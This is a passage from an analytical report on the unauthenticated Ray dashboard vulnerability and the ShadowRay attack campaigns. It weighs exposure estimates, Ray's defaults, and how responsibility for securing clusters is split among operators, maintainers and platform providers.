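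Under new rules that took effect on 25 August 2026, numbering authorities should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, as Ray's did. They may make an exception for defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". Anyscale could point to years of warnings about untrusted networks, but a critic could reply that the early ones did not mention the dashboard. The rules do not apply to existing records, so they do not revive VulnCheck's entry.

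The withdrawal was a practical setback for people who rely on scanners, because VulnCheck's entry had named Ray 2.52.0 as affected and the NVD leaves rejected entries out of its search results by default. By 17 December 2025, MITRE had added the sentence about token authentication to the 2023 record but left the fields for affected products and versions at "n/a".

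## Who is responsible for securing a Ray cluster

Anyscale's argument depends on the people and organisations that run Ray clusters to keep strangers off their networks. Oligo's reports of March 2024 and November 2025 are the main evidence that many did not.

### The first campaign

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported hundreds of compromised Ray clusters. The victims included medical companies, video-analytics companies and universities. Most of the clusters had cryptocurrency miners or remote-control software installed by attackers.

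The machines also held credentials for company databases, cloud accounts and outside services such as OpenAI, Slack and Stripe. Oligo had evidence that attackers copied scrambled passwords from some machines. For most of the other credentials, it showed only that an intruder could have taken them, which is still reason enough to replace them.

The oldest intrusion Oligo found dates from 5 September 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox privately reported the problem to Anyscale and more than two months before researchers published their findings, so attackers did not need the CVE record to find the missing authentication. The first miner Oligo noticed was installed on 21 February 2024, so most of the mining may have been more recent than Oligo's phrase "at least 7 months" suggests.

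Oligo estimated that the computing power at risk was worth "almost a billion USD". The only price it gave was $858,480 a year, Amazon's highest rate for renting one GPU machine. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year, or about 2,000 for seven months. Hundreds of clusters could contain that many machines, but they would be worth a billion dollars only if all the machines were the most expensive kind. One compromised machine that Oligo showed in an image had A6000 GPUs, a much cheaper workstation model.

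One cluster in Oligo's second report suggests that the estimate could be far off. Oligo valued the cluster, which had more than a thousand machines, at $3 million to $4 million a year, or at most about $4,000 per machine. At that rate, a billion dollars would rent 250,000 machines for a year. Oligo did not publish the number or types of machines behind its estimate, so nobody can check it. The figure is also a rental price, so it does not measure what victims lost or what attackers earned.

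### The second campaign

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), which Oligo published on 18 November 2025, described a new campaign. Different attackers had been using the same gap, possibly since September 2024. They mined cryptocurrency, stole database credentials, tried to knock websites offline and used hijacked clusters to look for new victims. Rival groups shut down each other's miners on the same machines. Oligo judged from the style of the code that a language model had written some of it.

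The attackers recovered quickly when companies acted against them. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account that distributed their software, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. The attackers could reach all 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets in one victim's shared storage.

Lumelsky and Elbaz partly agreed with Anyscale about the cause. They called the problem a configuration vulnerability and wrote that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". But they also blamed the lack of a patch and the assumption that users would secure their own clusters.

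### How many clusters were exposed

Published counts range from 315 to more than 230,000, partly because they measure different things.

Oligo's 2024 headline referred to thousands of compromised servers, while its text counted hundreds of compromised clusters. Both can be true, since a cluster contains many machines. Two days later, *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 315 hosts with publicly visible Ray dashboards. Usually only the head node serves a dashboard, so a cluster of twenty machines could appear as a single host. If each host represents a cluster, Censys's count is compatible with Oligo's.

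Censys also reported an exposed login page on 77% of the hosts, although Ray had no login. The pages may have belonged to other programs on the same machines, or to proxies that check visitors before they reach the dashboard. If they belonged to proxies, some of the 315 dashboards were not open to the public.

By November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000. They showed the growth with a map and a graph from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, but Oligo did not estimate how many.

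| Count | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oligo, March 2024: hundreds of clusters, "thousands" of servers | Systems Oligo considered compromised | How Oligo counted them |
| Censys, 28 March 2024: 315 hosts | Dashboards visible from the internet | Ray versions, and whether each dashboard accepted jobs |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025: more than 230,000 servers | Servers on the internet that appeared to run Ray | The number of honeypots and of victims |

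In a caption in its 2025 report, Oligo calls this a tenfold increase, but in the text it says it had seen only "a few thousand" exposed servers in its first investigation. A tenfold rise to 230,000 would have to start from about 23,000. Oligo may be comparing Shodan's figures with each other in the caption, since the graph begins in April 2024, but it does not explain the difference.

The 230,000 figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast exposure grew, and it is not a count of victims. But even if 99% of those servers were decoys, 2,300 real ones would remain, so it is unlikely that only a handful of careless operators were involved.

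### What Ray did by default

Oligo argued that Ray itself was partly to blame for the exposure because its dashboard "always binds on 0.0.0.0", meaning that it accepts connections sent to any of the machine's network addresses. A dashboard bound to 127.0.0.1 would accept connections only from the machine itself.

Oligo was wrong to say "always". Ray's *Cluster Management CLI*, a reference page for the command-line tool, gave 127.0.0.1 as the dashboard's default address in April 2024. So did Ray's guide to the dashboard, which Oligo cited for its claim. The guide makes an exception for containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so users have to choose another address to make the dashboard reachable from outside. The guide's example uses 0.0.0.0.

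Oligo had a better case about KubeRay, the software that runs Ray clusters on Kubernetes. Ray's configuration guide for KubeRay recommends 0.0.0.0 on the head node "for most use-cases", so that programs outside the Ray cluster can reach the dashboard. But the guide's sample configuration also uses a network setting called ClusterIP, which makes the dashboard reachable only from inside the Kubernetes cluster. An operator who copied the sample would have to take another step to expose the dashboard to the internet. Ray's developers also write, in the notes to Ray's port-checking tool, that software listening on 0.0.0.0 is not reachable from the internet in most deployments.

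Companies often run many teams' software on one Kubernetes cluster, and the KubeRay guide shows how a program in another team's namespace can connect to Ray Client. The sample configuration blocks connections from the internet, but others in the company can still connect unless someone adds further restrictions.

An undated thread on Ray's forum, *Cannot connect to cluster other than using loopback address on head node*, shows why operators moved away from the closed default. A user who had created a cluster on Amazon's cloud from one of Ray's templates could not submit jobs from a laptop, because the dashboard listened only on 127.0.0.1. The user knew about forwarding the port through a tunnel but wanted something easier to automate. Someone replied that the example "should have better defaults" and suggested making the dashboard more open by changing its address in the start command.

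The user had also opened Ray Client's port, 10001, in the cloud firewall. Port 6379, which the head node uses to coordinate the cluster, was already listening on every address. The cluster therefore needed a firewall even with the dashboard closed.

Ray's dashboard was safer by default than Oligo claimed, but the default did not suit people who wanted to use a cluster from another machine, which is the main reason to have one. When they made the dashboard reachable over the network, Ray did not authenticate the people who connected to it.

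### The case for holding operators responsible

Only the operator knows who should be able to reach a cluster, and usually only the operator can change the firewall around it. Ray's documentation also made operators responsible for securing their clusters, though its early warnings did not mention the dashboard. Oligo criticized Anyscale but also told readers in 2024 that "the technical burden of securing open source is yours", and it repeated the advice in 2025.

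The usual reply is that many operators did not know what they were exposing. Oligo wrote that the industry experts it consulted had not heard of the Jobs API in Ray's dashboard, but did not say how many it had consulted. Kime (2024) argued in *ShadowRay Vulnerability* that AI specialists concentrate on getting results from their models and lack security expertise. Kime recommended that companies add security staff to AI teams or have such staff oversee them.

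That remedy leaves the responsibility with the operator's employer. This seems fair for a large company, which can afford to pay someone to check the firewall around machines that cost it millions of dollars a year. It is harder to apply to startups and research labs, which, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz, owned many of the exposed servers. Even careful operators were not entirely safe, because attackers could use the 2025 browser flaw to reach a dashboard that listened only on the developer's own laptop.

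Anyscale first responded to the attacks by releasing a tool on 27 March 2024 that helps operators check whether their own clusters are exposed. The tool runs on the cluster and lists the ports Ray is using on each machine. An internet server hosted by Anyscale then tries to connect to those ports. This is more informative than reading a configuration file, because it tests whether an outsider can reach the ports.

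Anyscale acknowledged the tool's limits. If a firewall redirects traffic from one port to another, the server may test the wrong port and report no problem. A warning can also mislead, because the tool doesn't test what is listening on an open port, which could be a program other than Ray or a dashboard behind a login.

According to its notes, the tool may also miss open ports on KubeRay and other container systems, where the port Ray uses internally may differ from the one exposed externally. Users following Ray's own instructions for these deployments would have opened the dashboard, so the tool was least reliable for some of the operators who most needed it. It also could not detect exposure to colleagues, and it helped only people who had heard of the problem. Anyscale said it might collect the results to learn how common such mistakes were, but the results would come mostly from operators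 careful enough to run the check.

### What the maintainers could have done

Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca Security made the bluntest case against Anyscale, telling VentureBeat that the only protection for some critical components was "a note on the last page of the documentation". Carpenter suggested to Kime that Ray could at least block access from outside the immediate local network by default. Ray's dashboard was already more restricted than that by default, because it was closed to other machines. But once an operator opened it to them, Ray accepted requests from anywhere, and Carpenter's suggestion would have helped.

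Carpenter also told Kime that Orca's scanner reports the Ray flaw as a configuration risk, because the fix is to change a setting. That is close to Anyscale's view, but Carpenter found it "disappointing" that Anyscale disputed the CVE instead of working on the problem. The two opinions are compatible, because even if an exposed cluster is the operator's mistake, the maintainers may be able to make that mistake less likely.

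Ray's maintainers can protect more clusters than any operator can. A new default protects everyone who upgrades and keeps it, while a warning helps only if operators read it and act on it. But according to Oligo's 2024 report, Anyscale put off authorization because it was complex to build and might break existing setups.

Redis, the database Ray once relied on, is a precedent for a smaller change. Its developers also designed it for trusted networks and warned users to keep it off the internet. By default it accepted connections on every network address, and its password was optional. Many operators left it exposed despite the warning, and attackers took over their machines.

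In 2016 the Redis developers added "protected mode" in version 3.2. If an operator has neither set a password nor chosen which addresses it should listen on, Redis answers only programs on the same machine. Other programs get an error message that explains the problem and how to fix it. Operators can turn protected mode off, but only deliberately.

Anyscale could have done something similar in 2023 by making an exposed dashboard refuse jobs from other machines until the operator either put an access check in front of it or confirmed that the network was private. That would have been simpler than building a full authentication system. It would also have avoided Anyscale's worry about a false sense of security, since an error message about an unsafe network is unlikely to reassure anyone. The case for this protection was arguably stronger for Ray than for Redis, because a stranger can do much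 more with Ray.

The official Redis container image turns off protected mode so that other containers can connect, which leaves the database unprotected if an operator then opens the port to the internet. Ray's Kubernetes instructions would probably have told people to turn off a similar safeguard. Some clusters would still have been exposed, but operators who installed Ray by hand would at least have seen the warning.

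### Platforms and deployment templates

Many operators never choose their cluster's security settings, because they start from a template or use a service that a cloud company has prepared. Whoever prepares the template or service knows more about the surrounding network than Ray's developers can, and can set up the firewall and login along with the cluster. According to Ray's security page, platform providers are responsible for this.

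Some cloud providers have accepted this responsibility. Alibaba Cloud's managed version of KubeRay gives each Ray cluster a dashboard address that works only inside the Kubernetes cluster, and the company tells customers not to make that address public.

Red Hat went further in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI software, and enforces three controls on every Ray cluster that a customer creates:

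- Network rules block traffic from other software on the same Kubernetes cluster.
- Mutual TLS protects traffic between the Ray cluster's machines, and the platform manages the certificates.
- Users reach the dashboard through their existing OpenShift AI login.

The first control closes the gap that the KubeRay sample leaves open to colleagues. The third identifies individual users, which Ray's shared token cannot do. Red Hat added these controls without waiting for Ray to become safe by default, which supports Anyscale's claim that security can come from outside Ray. But building them took a company with its own platform and engineers, and they protect only that company's customers. Someone who rents a few cloud machines and installs Ray by hand has no platform provider to rely on.

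Red Hat said it had begun contributing the controls to KubeRay, which would make them available to people who don't buy OpenShift. KubeRay's maintainers could also turn on Ray's token check in their templates. According to Ray's guide to tokens on Kubernetes, KubeRay 1.6.0 and later creates the token and gives it to every machine when an operator requests authentication in the cluster's configuration.

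Ray's own documentation advised using 0.0.0.0 on Kubernetes, so template writers are not quite a third party separate from Ray's maintainers. The two groups are now becoming more separate. As InfoQ's *CNCF Accepts KubeRay as a Sandbox Project* (2026) reported in November, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes, now governs KubeRay, while Ray belongs to the PyTorch Foundation. Ray's developers and KubeRay's will have to coordinate if they want a cluster to be equally safe however an operator starts it.
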